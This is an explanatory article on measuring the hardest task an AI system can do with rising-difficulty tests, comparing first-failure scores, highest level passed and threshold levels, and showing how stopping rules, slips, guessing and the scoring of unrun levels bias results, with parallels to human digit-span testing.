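# Measuring the Hardest Task an AI System Can Do: Rising-Difficulty Tests and Their Stopping Rules

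## Tests that raise difficulty step by step, and what a maximum can mean

A rising-difficulty test gives a person or a machine the same kind of task at increasing sizes and reports the largest size at which the test-taker still succeeds. Psychologists measure short-term memory this way, with longer and longer lists of digits. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same design for puzzles, arithmetic and counting because a program can always generate a larger problem, while a fixed set of questions stops being useful once models answer nearly all of them correctly. The result is usually a single number, such as "nine disks" or "seven digits", which readers tend to take as the hardest task the system can do.

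Counting letters is about the simplest test of this kind. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave it to 205 language models. The prompt asked how many times the letter "a" occurs in a sequence made up only of that letter, separated by commas. The first sequence had one letter, the next had two, and so on up to a ceiling of 3,000. Each model got one attempt per length, and only the exact number counted as correct. A run could end before the ceiling, for example after ten replies in a row with no readable number.

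This is a *difficulty ladder*, a series of versions of one task ordered from easy to hard by some quantity, here the number of letters. A *level* is one rung of the ladder, such as "sequences of 40 letters". A *trial* is one attempt at a task of a given level, ending in a pass or a fail. The *success curve* is the probability of passing a trial as a function of level, which the tester has to infer from the passes and fails. A *slip* is an isolated failure at a level the system usually passes. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, counted correctly at every length up to 317 apart from a few slips, then broke down within a narrow range of lengths. A *stopping rule* is the condition under which testing ends before the tester has tried every level.

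### Four readings of one record

"The hardest task it can do" has at least four meanings, and an ordinary puzzle is enough to show how they differ. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use it as one of nine scalable puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They propose a rough model of failure in which a system that gets each move right with probability p gets all L moves right with a probability of about p to the power L.

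Suppose a system gets 99.9% of moves right. The table gives its chance of a complete solution at each size under that model, and the results of one plausible run with one trial per level. With fewer than five disks, its chance is above 98%, and it passes all of those levels in this run.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Chance of a pass | One possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | pass |
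| 6 | 63 | 94% | pass |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | pass |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | fail |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | pass |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | pass |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | fail |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | fail |

The *first-failure score* is the last level the system passes before its first failure when the tester runs the levels in rising order. Here it is 7. The *highest level passed* is the hardest level the system passes at least once when the tester tries them all, and here it is 10. A *threshold level* is the level at which the success curve falls to a stated probability. When levels are whole numbers, this is in practice the last level where the chance of success is at or above that probability, which is 9 disks for 50% and 5 disks for 95%. The same system therefore has a maximum of 5, 7, 9 or 10, each correct under its own definition. A tester who stopped at the first failure would never have run levels 9 to 12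 and could have reported only the 7.

The first-failure score and the highest level passed describe a particular run, and both may change if the run is repeated. How much the first-failure score changes depends heavily on how many trials the system has to get through on the way up. The highest level passed also rises with more attempts. Given ten trials at 11 disks instead of one, this system would have about a 75% chance of passing at least one. The threshold levels are properties of the success curve, so they do not change between runs and have to be estimated rather than read off a single string of passes and fails.

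The better reading depends on what the number is for. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, argues for a strict version of the first-failure score called the "Zero-Error Horizon", which is the largest size for which a model solves every task of that size or smaller. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answering directly without a calculator, has a horizon of 126. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 when the correct answer is 10,414. Its horizon for telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones is 4, because it fails on the five-digit string 11000.

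Sato argues for this score because a user in a bank or a power station needs to know about careless errors on small tasks, which an average can hide. The score also comes with a specific wrong answer that anyone can check. But Sato acknowledges that if a variant of a model with a horizon of 100 makes one stray error at size 10, its horizon drops to 9. Something similar happens in the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models. The version with 1.5 billion parameters has a horizon of 20 and the version with 3 billion has a horizon of 15, although the larger one gets more products right over the whole range up to 99 × 99 (79.3% against 75.9%). The horizon is useful as a warning about careless errors but not very reliable for ranking multiplication skill, at least for models this close together.

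Other evaluators set a required accuracy and look for the point where a model drops below it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of step-by-step deduction, reports the first tested size at which accuracy falls below the required level. This is one tested size above the threshold level as defined here. Utsho and colleagues instead use the level at which accuracy falls most steeply.

### When the readings agree

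All four readings give the same answer if the system is always right up to some level and always wrong beyond it. In that case, one trial per level is enough to find that level. The more gradually the success rate falls as difficulty rises, the more the readings differ.

How gradual a decline looks depends partly on the ladder. Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles that Utsho and colleagues use, asks the player to swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one free cell. Its shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which grows much more slowly than the Tower of Hanoi's. The same system, with 99.9% accuracy per move, has a threshold level of 6 checkers of each colour at 95% and 25 at 50%, compared with 5 and 9 disks on the Tower of Hanoi. On both puzzles, it stays above 95% for solutions of up to 51 moves and above 50% for solutions of up to 692. Because the Tower of Hanoi roughly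 doubles the number of moves at each level, it covers that range in only a few levels, and the decline looks abrupt. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently at each move, which may not be true of real models, but it is a reason to be careful about reading much into a sharp drop on a ladder whose levels get longer exponentially.

Different ways of scoring the maximum can disagree even when accuracy drops steeply. In the counting test, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the sequence at which the model lost count, so the 50% and 95% levels should usually lie close together. The first-failure score would still have been wrong, because Dai and Fan found that the first wrong answer was an isolated slip in 284 of 296 measurements. The first failure marks the model's limit only if the model makes no slips on easier tasks.

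### Digit span, the human version

Psychologists have long faced this problem in the digit span test, in which an examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it, either in the same order or backwards. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 adults the version from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The lists ran from two digits to nine, with two lists at each length. Testing ended when a person got both lists of the same length wrong, so a single lapse of attention did not end the test.

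The stopping rule is fairly standard, but the scoring varies more. Duncan and colleagues added up the digits a person recalled correctly, so that long lists counted for more. Other researchers count the correct trials, or report only the list length a person could manage, which is the span in the strict sense.

Two people can have the same span but different numbers of correct trials, as the backward test in Emfield and Neider's *Evaluating visual and auditory contributions to the cognitive restoration effect* (2014) illustrates. The test always ran for 14 trials. Lists started at three digits, grew by one after two correct answers and shrank by one after a mistake, and the span was the last length with two correct. Suppose two people both get the first ten trials right, which takes them through lengths three to seven. One then misses all four remaining trials, and the other misses every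 second one. Both have a span of 7, but the first has 10 correct trials and the second has 12. The span does not reflect the second person's two extra correct trials, even though they were at or near the limit. Emfield and Neider chose the span because they wanted a measure of capacity, while some earlier studies of the same question had used the number of correct trials.

A computer version of the digit span test, described in Borchert's *Auditory Digit Span Test*, reports several scores. It runs for 14 trials, adding a digit after a correct answer and removing one after two errors in a row. It records the last length recalled correctly before the first two consecutive errors (the traditional span), the longest list recalled correctly at any point, and the length the person should get right half the time. Someone who fails twice at eight digits has a traditional span of 7 but may still recall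 eight digits a few trials later. The procedure comes from Woods and colleagues (2011), who found in *Improving digit span assessment of short-term verbal memory* that their new average-based score, which corresponds to the 50% level, varied less and agreed better between repeat tests than the traditional scores did. The study tested people, but the improvement is likely due to the new score using every trial, a reason that isn't specific to people.

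### What AI ladders raise, and the assumption they share

The largest rising-difficulty tests for AI in 2025 and 2026 use puzzles whose difficulty can be adjusted. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 "NP-complete" problems, such as planning a short tour through many cities. A proposed answer to one of these problems is quick to check, but no known method finds a correct answer quickly in every case. The researchers set ten levels per problem by changing the number of variables, the size of a graph or something similar, aiming for more than 90% success at level 1 and less than 10% at level 10. They ran 90 trials per level, so each level yields a pass rate rather than a single pass or fail. Utsho and colleagues make their puzzles harder by adding disks or checkers, scrambling a Rubik's Cube with more random turns, and leaving more cells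 empty in a Sudoku.

All of these tests depend on the assumption that a larger size is harder for every system. Without it, a tester could infer nothing about level 9 from a failure at level 8, and would have no reason to stop there.

The assumption that higher levels are harder is often roughly true but sometimes plainly false. In 3-SAT, a common logic puzzle, the solver must make each variable true or false so that a list of short clauses is satisfied. Utsho and colleagues note that random puzzles of this kind are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, so adding clauses beyond that point does not keep making them harder. In their water-jug puzzle, measuring out four litres takes six steps with jugs of three and five litres but only one with jugs of four and a hundred litres, even though the second puzzle has far more possible states. On Sato's multiplication ladder, the 1.5-billion-parameter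 Qwen model got 20 × 19 right but failed at 1 × 21, which is on a higher level only because 21 is larger than 20.

Yang and colleagues deal with this by having experts set the difficulty parameters and then checking that models' success rates fall from level to level. They doubt that any single measure of difficulty could work for all NP-complete problems. Their check is sensible, but it confirms the order of the levels only for the models they tested. A new model with different strengths could succeed more often on level 6 than on level 5.

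### Why evaluators stop early

The main reason is money. Running the NP-complete ladder cost Yang and colleagues about $10 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and $522 for its o3-mini. Most of the gap comes from the length of the replies. Reasoning models like o3-mini work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and o3-mini produced 110 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), nearly twelve times as many as GPT-4o-mini. On 3-SAT, a single correct solution from DeepSeek-R1 took 10,000 to 20,000 tokens.

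Hard levels usually cost the most to run. A full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has more than a million moves, and a tester who already knows that a model fails at 12 disks is unlikely to want to pay for it. Strict scores also require many checks. Sato's horizon requires every task at every size, and the number of products to check grows with the square of the horizon.

Very long replies also make failures harder to interpret. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, often reached a 7,500-token limit on 3-SAT while still working, so most of its failures there were replies cut off before they gave an answer. These trials are the most expensive to run, yet they provide the least evidence of whether the model could have solved the puzzle.

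A model may still be passing at the hardest level of a test. One of the NP-complete problems asks for a short string that contains every string on a list, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half of these at level 10, where the prompts were over 50,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues decided not to build harder levels because every other model had already dropped below 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% threshold level on this problem is therefore a *censored score*, meaning that it is known only to be at least 10.

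## What the level of the first failure measures

To get a first-failure score of 4, a system has to pass levels 1, 2 and 3 on the way. Call the chances of passing each level p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. If results at different levels are independent, the chance of passing all of the first k levels is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Each level in the unbroken run of passes adds one to the score, so the expected score is the sum of these products:

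expected first-failure score = p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + …

The pass rate at level 1 appears in every term, while the pass rate at the top level appears only in the last. Errors on easy tasks therefore lower the score more than errors on hard ones.

### A five-level example

Suppose a ladder has five levels, and a system passes them with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. Its 50% threshold level is 4. The table shows how likely each score is if the tester stops at the first failure, and if the tester instead runs every level once and reports the highest level passed.

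| Level | Chance of passing it | Chance of passing it and all levels below | Chance that it is the first-failure score | Chance that it is the highest level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 99% | 99.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 95% | 94.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 75.2% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.6% | 30.1% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The third column holds the products. For level 3, the product is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.752. The column sums to 0.990 + 0.941 + 0.752 + 0.376 + 0.075 = 3.13, which is the mean first-failure score. The chance of scoring exactly 3 is the chance of passing three levels minus the chance of passing four, or 0.752 − 0.376 = 0.376. Only 37.6% of runs pass level 4, where the success curve crosses 50%, so the other 62% score below that level.

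The calculation for the highest level passed starts at level 5, which the system passes with probability 0.20. Its highest level is 4 if it fails level 5 and passes level 4, which has probability 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. The probability for level 3 is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the lower levels follow the same pattern. The mean highest level passed is 5 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.076 + 1 × 0.004 = 3.72.

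In any single run, the highest level passed is at least as high as the first-failure score, so the gap between the two averages always has the same direction. Researchers who study perception found this long ago with the "method of limits". In the rising version, as Tan and Pizlo describe it in *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, the experimenter starts with a stimulus too weak to notice and strengthens it in small steps. The threshold is halfway between the last "no" and the first "yes". The falling version starts with a clear stimulus and weakens it. Herrick's *Relationships Among Assumptions of the Method of Limits* (1968) showed that probability alone makes the average threshold lower in rising series than in falling ones. That derivation assumed a symmetrical response curve, but Herrick's *Psychophysical Methodology* (1969) required only that a "yes" become more likely as the stimulus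 gets stronger.

A difficulty ladder has the same structure, with a failure in place of a "yes". Climbing until the first failure gives the first-failure score, and working down from the top until the first pass gives the highest level passed. The "method of constant stimuli" presents each intensity many times, and Herrick's 1968 analysis also put its average threshold midway between the rising and falling averages. In the five-level example, running all five levels gives an average of 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 3.44 levels passed, about halfway between the average first-failure score of 3.13 and the average highest level passed of 3.72.

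These calculations treat each trial as independent, and there is some evidence that language models behave this way. Dai and Fan ran ten of their models five more times each, around the length where the model loses count. At any given length, a model's five replies agreed about as often as independent draws would. This was true even of a model set to temperature zero, which is meant to make replies repeatable. So a mistake at 47 letters in one run is a poor guide to where the model will make a mistake in the next.

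### A score with no limit behind it

Now suppose a system has no limit at all. It could handle tasks of any size, but it slips on a fixed share e of them, whatever their size. The chance of passing the first k levels is (1 − e)ᵏ, and the expected first-failure score is

(1 − e) + (1 − e)² + (1 − e)³ + … = (1 − e)/e.

With a slip rate of 2%, a system passes an average of 0.98/0.02 = 49 levels before its first failure. With a slip rate of 1%, the average is 99. These scores differ only because the second system slips half as often, but a reader would probably conclude that it can handle tasks twice as large.

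The level of the first failure is also a crude measure of carefulness. If a system has a 2% chance of slipping at each level, about one run in ten ends within the first five levels, and about one in ten gets through the first 114. A single run of the same system could easily give either result.

A constant slip rate is a simplification, because longer tasks usually offer more chances to go wrong. The system from the Tower of Hanoi example, which gets 99.9% of moves right, has an even chance of solving a task of 692 moves. But on a ladder whose levels need one move, two moves, three moves and so on, climbing to level 692 without a failure would take about 240,000 correct moves in a row, and half of the system's runs get no higher than level 36. On the Tower of Hanoi, which has far fewer levels over the same range, its median first-failure score is 8 disks, one below its 50% threshold level.

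It is unclear how well a constant error rate per step describes real models. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that it fitted the results of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) on a set of research and engineering tasks, counting each minute of human working time as a step. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. The same paper points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the rate appear to fall even if it were constant within each task. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress later are mostly easy.

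Other results suggest the opposite. In *seqBench* (2025), a test of multi-step reasoning, a mistake at step 5 was much more likely when the problem had 80 steps than when it had 20. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents and found that, for most of them, success fell faster from short to medium tasks than a constant error rate would predict. But average success was about the same on long tasks (51%) and very long ones (52%), so the decline did not keep getting steeper.

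If long problems raise the error rate at every step, the success rate drops sooner as difficulty rises, and the level at which the system succeeds half the time moves down towards the level of its first failure. If the error rate falls during a task, the two levels move further apart.

### The spacing of the levels

The tester chooses how many levels lie below the model's limit, and that choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model fails 2% of tasks at every length up to 300 and all tasks longer than that. If the tester gives one task at every length, the model must pass 300 in a row to reach its limit, which has a probability of 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If the tester uses only every tenth length, the model needs 30 passes in a row, and the probability rises to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

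| Lengths tried | Passes needed to reach 300 | Chance of reaching 300 without a slip | Mean first-failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every length | 300 | 0.2% | 49 |
| Every 5th | 60 | 30% | 172 |
| Every 10th | 30 | 55% | 223 |
| Every 50th | 6 | 89% | 280 |

The model is the same in every row. Wide spacing also has a drawback, since limits of 300 and 349 give the same result on a ladder that tests only every 50th length.

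Dai and Fan used their own records to check the effect of spacing, keeping only every fifth length. The first wrong answer moved up by 4 letters in the median measurement and by 12 on average. These shifts are far smaller than those in the table, probably because the measured limit was 50 letters or fewer in half of their measurements, so the first error could not move far.

Herrick predicted the same pattern for perception in 1968. As the steps get larger, the average threshold goes up in rising series and down in falling ones, so the two come closer together. The effect of step size on repeatability is less clear. Herrick's theory predicts that thresholds vary more with larger steps, but *An Optimum Interval in the Assessment of Pain Threshold* (1967) reports a heat experiment in which they varied more with small steps.

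Rules that allow several failures before stopping reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *How Much Bias in answer till 3 wrong?*, Wolfe and Linacre (2000) simulated a test that ends after three wrong answers in a row and warned against using that rule when the items are closely spaced in difficulty.

### Lucky guesses and the highest level passed

Running every level and reporting the highest one passed prevents a slip on an easy level from lowering the score. However, a single lucky guess on a hard level can then make the score too high.

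How much this matters depends on the type of answer. Suppose a ladder has 20 levels, and a system answers every level correctly through level 10 and guesses after that. The table gives its average score under both definitions.

| Type of answer | Chance of a lucky guess | Mean first-failure score | Mean highest level passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Three options | 1 in 3 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
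| Four options | 1 in 4 | 10.3 | 17.2 |
| Open answer | 1 in 100 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

On yes-or-no questions, the highest level passed measures almost nothing about a system that guesses when it can't solve a level. Its highest pass is on average one level below the top of the ladder, so it would score about 39 on a 40-level ladder. Guessing raises its first-failure score by only one level on average, because it soon guesses wrong.

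*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) observes that, on its tasks, larger problems are harder to solve by educated guessing. Increasing a problem's size makes a guess less likely to be right when the number of possible answers grows with it, but a coin flip is right half the time about whether a string contains an even number of ones, however long the string is.

Open answers protect much better against lucky guesses. In *Towards a reliable measure of motor working memory*, every participant heard lists of two to nine digits, and the score was the longest list repeated without an error. Someone who has forgotten one digit has about a one in ten chance of guessing it. Dai and Fan's counting test also gives credit only for the exact number. A model that has narrowed the answer to 20 neighbouring numbers and picks one at random is right 5% of the time.

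But even 5% adds up over hundreds of levels, and real models' guesses are spread unevenly. In Dai and Fan's test, models that had lost count often answered with round numbers. A model that loses count at 50 letters and then always answers "500" will be right at a length of 500. If the tester runs every length, the model's highest level passed will be 500.

When a test has to use two-option answers, testers can run several trials at each level and require more than half to be correct. *White Matter Correlates of Domain-Specific Working Memory* describes a test in which people heard two lists of digits and said whether they were the same. Testing stopped when a person scored below 75% at some list length, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The longest lists had six digits, and there were ten trials at that length. Someone guessing on all ten would have about a 5% chance of reaching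 75%, compared with a 50% chance of passing a single trial.

### When the first failure is worth reporting

The sensitivity to slips is an advantage if the user is worried about slips. A model with a 2% chance of error on each of 50 small calculations has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. Sato argues for a strict score with this kind of risk in mind.

Sato's multiplication results also show that the strict score can reveal a pattern in a model's errors that average accuracy does not. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. If the smaller model's errors were scattered evenly over that range, it would have had less than a one in a million chance of getting all 1,089 products up to 33 × 33 right. Its errors must be concentrated among larger factors, which is useful to know for anyone who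 only needs small products.

The difference between 33 and 42 is less reliable. Sato repeated the measurement with five wordings of the prompt, and under one of them the smaller model reached 46 and the larger one 40. For safety-critical uses, Sato advises trying several wordings and taking the lowest result, which makes sense for setting a safety margin but not for ranking models.

The first-failure score also has the advantage that, unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on where the ladder ends, as long as the system fails somewhere on it. On products up to 20 × 20, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is almost as accurate as the 72-billion one, and the gap only becomes clear over a wider range. Their horizons are 22 and 42, and the tester didn't have to choose a range to find them.

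The score can also estimate capacity with little testing, because the test ends at the first failure. This works only if the success curve drops sharply at the limit and slips below it are rare enough. Multiplying the slip rate by the number of levels below the limit gives roughly the chance that a slip ends the run too early, provided the result is well under 1. A puzzle with 12 levels below the limit and a slip rate of 0.1% gives 0.012, so about 99% of runs reach the limit. The counting test, where early slips were so common, had far more levels. To reach its limit of 317 letters without a slip in 90% of runs, Claude Fable 5 could slip on no more than about one task in 3,000.

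## Stopping rules and the scoring of levels never run

Many tests allow more than one failure before they end, so that a single slip doesn't decide the score. Stopping rules vary considerably, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| Testing ends when | Main risk |
|---|---|
| one trial fails | A slip ends the test far below the limit |
| several trials in a row fail | On closely spaced levels, an unlucky series of failures ends the test early |
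| every trial at a level fails | A lucky guess lets the system climb past its limit |
| accuracy at a level falls below a cut-off | With few trials per level, one extra error can end the test |
| the budget runs out, or the replies become unreadable | The score depends on the resources allowed as well as on ability |
| the estimate is precise enough | The precision comes from a statistical model, which may be wrong |

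Tests for people mostly stop after a set number of failures. *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025) gives several examples from tests for children. In the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, the Block Design test has 13 items and ends after two errors in a row, while the Similarities test has 23 items and ends after three. The TROG-2 grammar test has 20 blocks of four questions, and each block tests one grammatical rule. A child who gets any question in a block wrong fails that block, and the test ends after five failed blocks in a row. The British Picture Vocabulary Scale has 12 blocks of 12 words and ends once a child makes eight or more errors in a block.

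These rules depend on what the test counts as mastery and on how easy it is to guess. The grammar test has a strict standard for passing a block but a lenient stopping rule. A child who gets 80% of the questions right fails 59% of the blocks, but the test ends only after five failures in a row. On the vocabulary test, the child picks one of four pictures, so guessing gives three right answers per block on average. A child who guesses every word has about a one in six chance of making fewer than eight errors and going on to the next block.

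A precision rule ends a test once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. *EuleApp©*, an adaptive test of early literacy, uses this rule. About a tenth of its tests don't reach the required precision within 60 items, and a separate rule covers those.

### Allowing more than one failure

Suppose a tester gives two trials per level on the five-level ladder from the previous section, whose pass rates are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, and stops when both trials at a level fail. The chance of getting past a level with pass rate p is 1 − (1 − p)². At level 4, this is 75% instead of 50%. The mean score, counting the last level with at least one pass, is

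0.9999 + 0.9974 + 0.9575 + 0.7181 + 0.2585 = 3.93,

compared with 3.13 for one trial per level. If the tester instead requires both trials to pass, the chance of getting past a level is p², and the mean score drops to 2.58. The system is the same and both tests give two trials per level, but the scores differ by more than a level.

The tester can also keep one trial per level and stop after two failures in a row. The mean highest level passed is then 3.64, only slightly less than the 3.72 from running all five levels, but the rule saves very few trials on such a short ladder.

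The benefit is much larger on a long ladder with a sharp limit. The model from the previous section fails 2% of tasks at every length up to 300 and all tasks beyond that. If the tester tries every length once and stops at the first failure, 99.8% of runs end before the model reaches its limit. Waiting for two failures in a row reduces this to 11%, and waiting for three reduces it to 0.2%. Waiting for three requires only two more trials beyond the limit than stopping at the first failure. This protection depends on failures up to the limit being independent, since clustered failures would end more runs early.

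Waiting for several failures in a row before stopping helps less when the success rate declines gradually over many levels. The test-taker then goes through a long stretch of levels where it fails fairly often but still succeeds more often than not. Three failures in a row become likely somewhere in that stretch because there are so many chances for them.

Wolfe and Linacre simulated this situation with the Rasch model, a simple *item response model*, which gives the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. If an item's difficulty is d logits above the test-taker's ability, that chance is 1/(1 + eᵈ). It is 50% when difficulty equals ability, 73% for an item one logit easier and 95% for an item three logits easier. The simulated test began three logits below the test-taker's ability, went up in equal steps and ended after three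 wrong answers in a row.

The average bias in the ability estimates was negligible, but the effect on individual test-takers could be "huge". Close spacing is a problem partly because it makes runs more likely to end too early. Under the formula, about 6% of runs end before they get within one logit of the test-taker's level when items are 0.1 logits apart. When items are 0.01 logits apart, about half do, even though the test-taker has at least a 73% chance of getting each item up to that point right.

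### A cut-off on accuracy

A test can run a batch of trials at each level and stop when accuracy is too low. This looks safer, because no single failure can end the test. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* uses such a rule, with eight levels, 20 trials per level for its simpler tasks, and a 95% cut-off. Its test continues if a model gets 19 of 20 trials right, which is exactly 95%, and stops if the model gets 18.

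Suppose a model's true accuracy is 98% at all eight levels, so it has no limit on this ladder and is comfortably above the cut-off. The chance of at most one error in 20 trials is

0.98²⁰ + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 0.94.

The model therefore has a 6% chance of falling below the cut-off at any one level. Its chance of getting through all eight levels is 0.94⁸, or about 61%, so in about 39% of runs the test reports a limit that doesn't exist. In 35% of runs, this happens before the last level and ends the test early.

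| True accuracy at every level | Chance of falling below the cut-off at a given level | Chance of doing so somewhere on eight levels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 98% | 6.0% | 39% |
| 95% | 26% | 91% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |

Errors in the other direction are also common. A model that is truly 90% accurate at some level should stop there, but 39% of the time it gets at least 19 of 20 right and moves up.

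The tester could make the rule more lenient by stopping only after three errors in 20 trials. The 98% model would then have a false limit in about 5.5% of runs instead of 39%, but a model with 90% accuracy would get past a level 68% of the time. Running more trials reduces both kinds of misjudgment. With 100 trials per level and the original cut-off, the 98% model has a false limit in 12% of runs, and the 90% model gets past a level only 6% of the time. However, each level then takes five times as many trials.

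### Running out of budget

A test can also end because the system has used up its output budget. Dai and Fan count each unreadable reply in their counting test as a failure. When ten unreadable replies in a row end a run, they report the score as limited by the output budget and do not use it as evidence of how far the model can count. They also keep the maximum reply length the same for every task. If it grew with the length of the sequence, the score would reflect both counting ability and the reply length allowed.

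Evaluators do not agree on how to score a trial that gives no answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* excludes replies that reach the length limit but counts a complete reply with no readable answer as wrong. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) varies the number of rules in a request. In all nine of its requests with 256 rules, the answer lost its structure completely, and the analysis leaves that level out of the fitted curve. The curve therefore shows how performance declines up to 128 rules, but not the complete failure at 256.

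Whether incomplete replies are left out or counted as failures can change a score a great deal. If a model completes 10 of 20 replies, gets 9 of those right and runs out of space on the rest, its accuracy is 90% if the incomplete replies are left out and 45% if they count as failures. Leaving them out probably makes a model look too good, since a model is more likely to run out of space on tasks it finds hard, but counting them as failures makes the score depend on how much a model writes.

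Models differ in how often they reach the output limit before answering. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a Qwen model gave a usable answer in 398 of 450 runs on a set of maths problems (88%), and DeepSeek models did so in 293 of 300 (98%) under the same limit. Five of the DeepSeek runs without an answer produced one with a higher limit, and three of those answers were right. The sample is tiny, but it shows why it isn't safe to score a missing answer as either a pass or a fail. Reporting the number of incomplete replies, and the accuracy with and without them, is the most informative approach.

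### Scoring levels that nobody ran

Once a test has stopped, the tester has to decide how to treat the *unrun levels*, which the system never tried. One option is to score them as wrong, as is common with intelligence tests such as the Stanford-Binet, where a person gets no credit for items after the stopping point. Another is to leave them out and report the share of completed trials that the system passed. A third is to fit a success curve to the completed trials and treat the rest as missing.

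The five-level ladder shows how much the first two options differ. The system's pass rates average 69% over the five levels. If the tester stops at the first failure and scores the unrun levels as wrong, the average result is 63%, which is too low because the system would have passed some of those levels. Leaving them out gives 75%, which is too high because they are the hardest levels on the ladder.

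Which option is worse depends on why the test stopped. Suppose the ladder had five more levels, all far beyond the system's ability. The system's true average would fall to 34%. Scoring unrun levels as wrong would give 31%, which is close, while leaving them out would give 74%. Leaving them out is more accurate for a system that passes 98% of tasks at each level of a 300-level ladder. Stopping at the first failure and scoring the rest as wrong gives an average of 16%, while leaving them out gives 92%. A tester who sees only a series of passes and one failure can't tell which case applies.

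He and Wolfe (2012), in *Treatment of Not-Administered Items on Individually Administered Intelligence Tests*, used a simulation to compare ways to score unseen items. They also varied the ability estimation method, test length and stopping rule. The ability estimates were worst when they scored unseen items as wrong. Treating those items as not presented, or giving partial credit for them, appeared to be more accurate.

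The choice mattered more for maximum likelihood estimates, which use only the test-taker's answers, than for Bayesian estimates. A Bayesian estimate starts from an assumption about how ability varies in the population, which keeps a short or unusual record from producing an extreme result. Bayesian estimates also tended to have smaller errors overall. They are useful for testing people, whose population is fairly well known, but it is less clear what population a new AI model belongs to.

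Scoring unseen items as wrong is easier to defend when the score is used only to compare people who took the same test. If the publisher's norms come from people tested under the same stopping rule, those people could also lose points for items they never saw. The total can then still rank test-takers, although a slip can lower one person's score much more than another's. This defence doesn't apply when the goal is to find the hardest task the test-taker can do.

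### When a fitted model can ignore the stopping rule

It may seem that a fitted curve must be biased too, because the unrun levels are missing precisely when the test-taker has done badly. But the stopping rule often drops out of the calculation. Suppose a system passes levels 1, 2 and 3, fails level 4, and never tries level 5 because the test ends at the first failure. The chance of these four results is

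p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × (1 − p₄).

If the tester had also run level 5, the system would have passed it with probability p₅ or failed it with probability 1 − p₅. Allowing for both possibilities multiplies the expression by p₅ + (1 − p₅), which is 1. The stopping rule also contributes a factor of 1, since the test was certain to stop after these four results, so neither level 5 nor the rule changes the expression.

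The *likelihood* is this expression viewed as a function of the unknown pass rates, or of the ability and difficulty behind them. Fitting a curve by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. Since the stopping rule doesn't change the likelihood, it doesn't change the best-fitting curve. A tester who had always planned to run those four trials would get the same estimate from the same results.

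When a test ends by a fixed rule such as "stop after three failures in a row", the missing results are ignorable, in the sense the statistician Donald Rubin gave the term in 1976. *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* gives two conditions for ignorability. The data must be missing at random, which here means that whether a result is missing depends only on results the tester has. The quantities that determine which results are missing must also be separate from those that determine the answers. A fixed stopping rule meets both conditions.

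When students choose to skip questions, the missing answers are usually nonignorable. A student may skip a question because it looks too hard, so whether the answer is missing is related to what it would have been, in a way the other answers don't fully reveal. He and Wolfe also call the data from tests that stop early nonignorable, but this is wrong if the decision to stop depends only on the recorded answers.

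The calculation would be wrong if an examiner ended the test because a child looked confused, or if the tester discarded replies that ran out of space. In both cases, the result is missing for a reason related to how the test-taker was coping with a task, which the recorded passes and failures don't fully capture. Keeping only the better of two attempts at a level would also make the calculation wrong, because the likelihood would leave out an actual failure.

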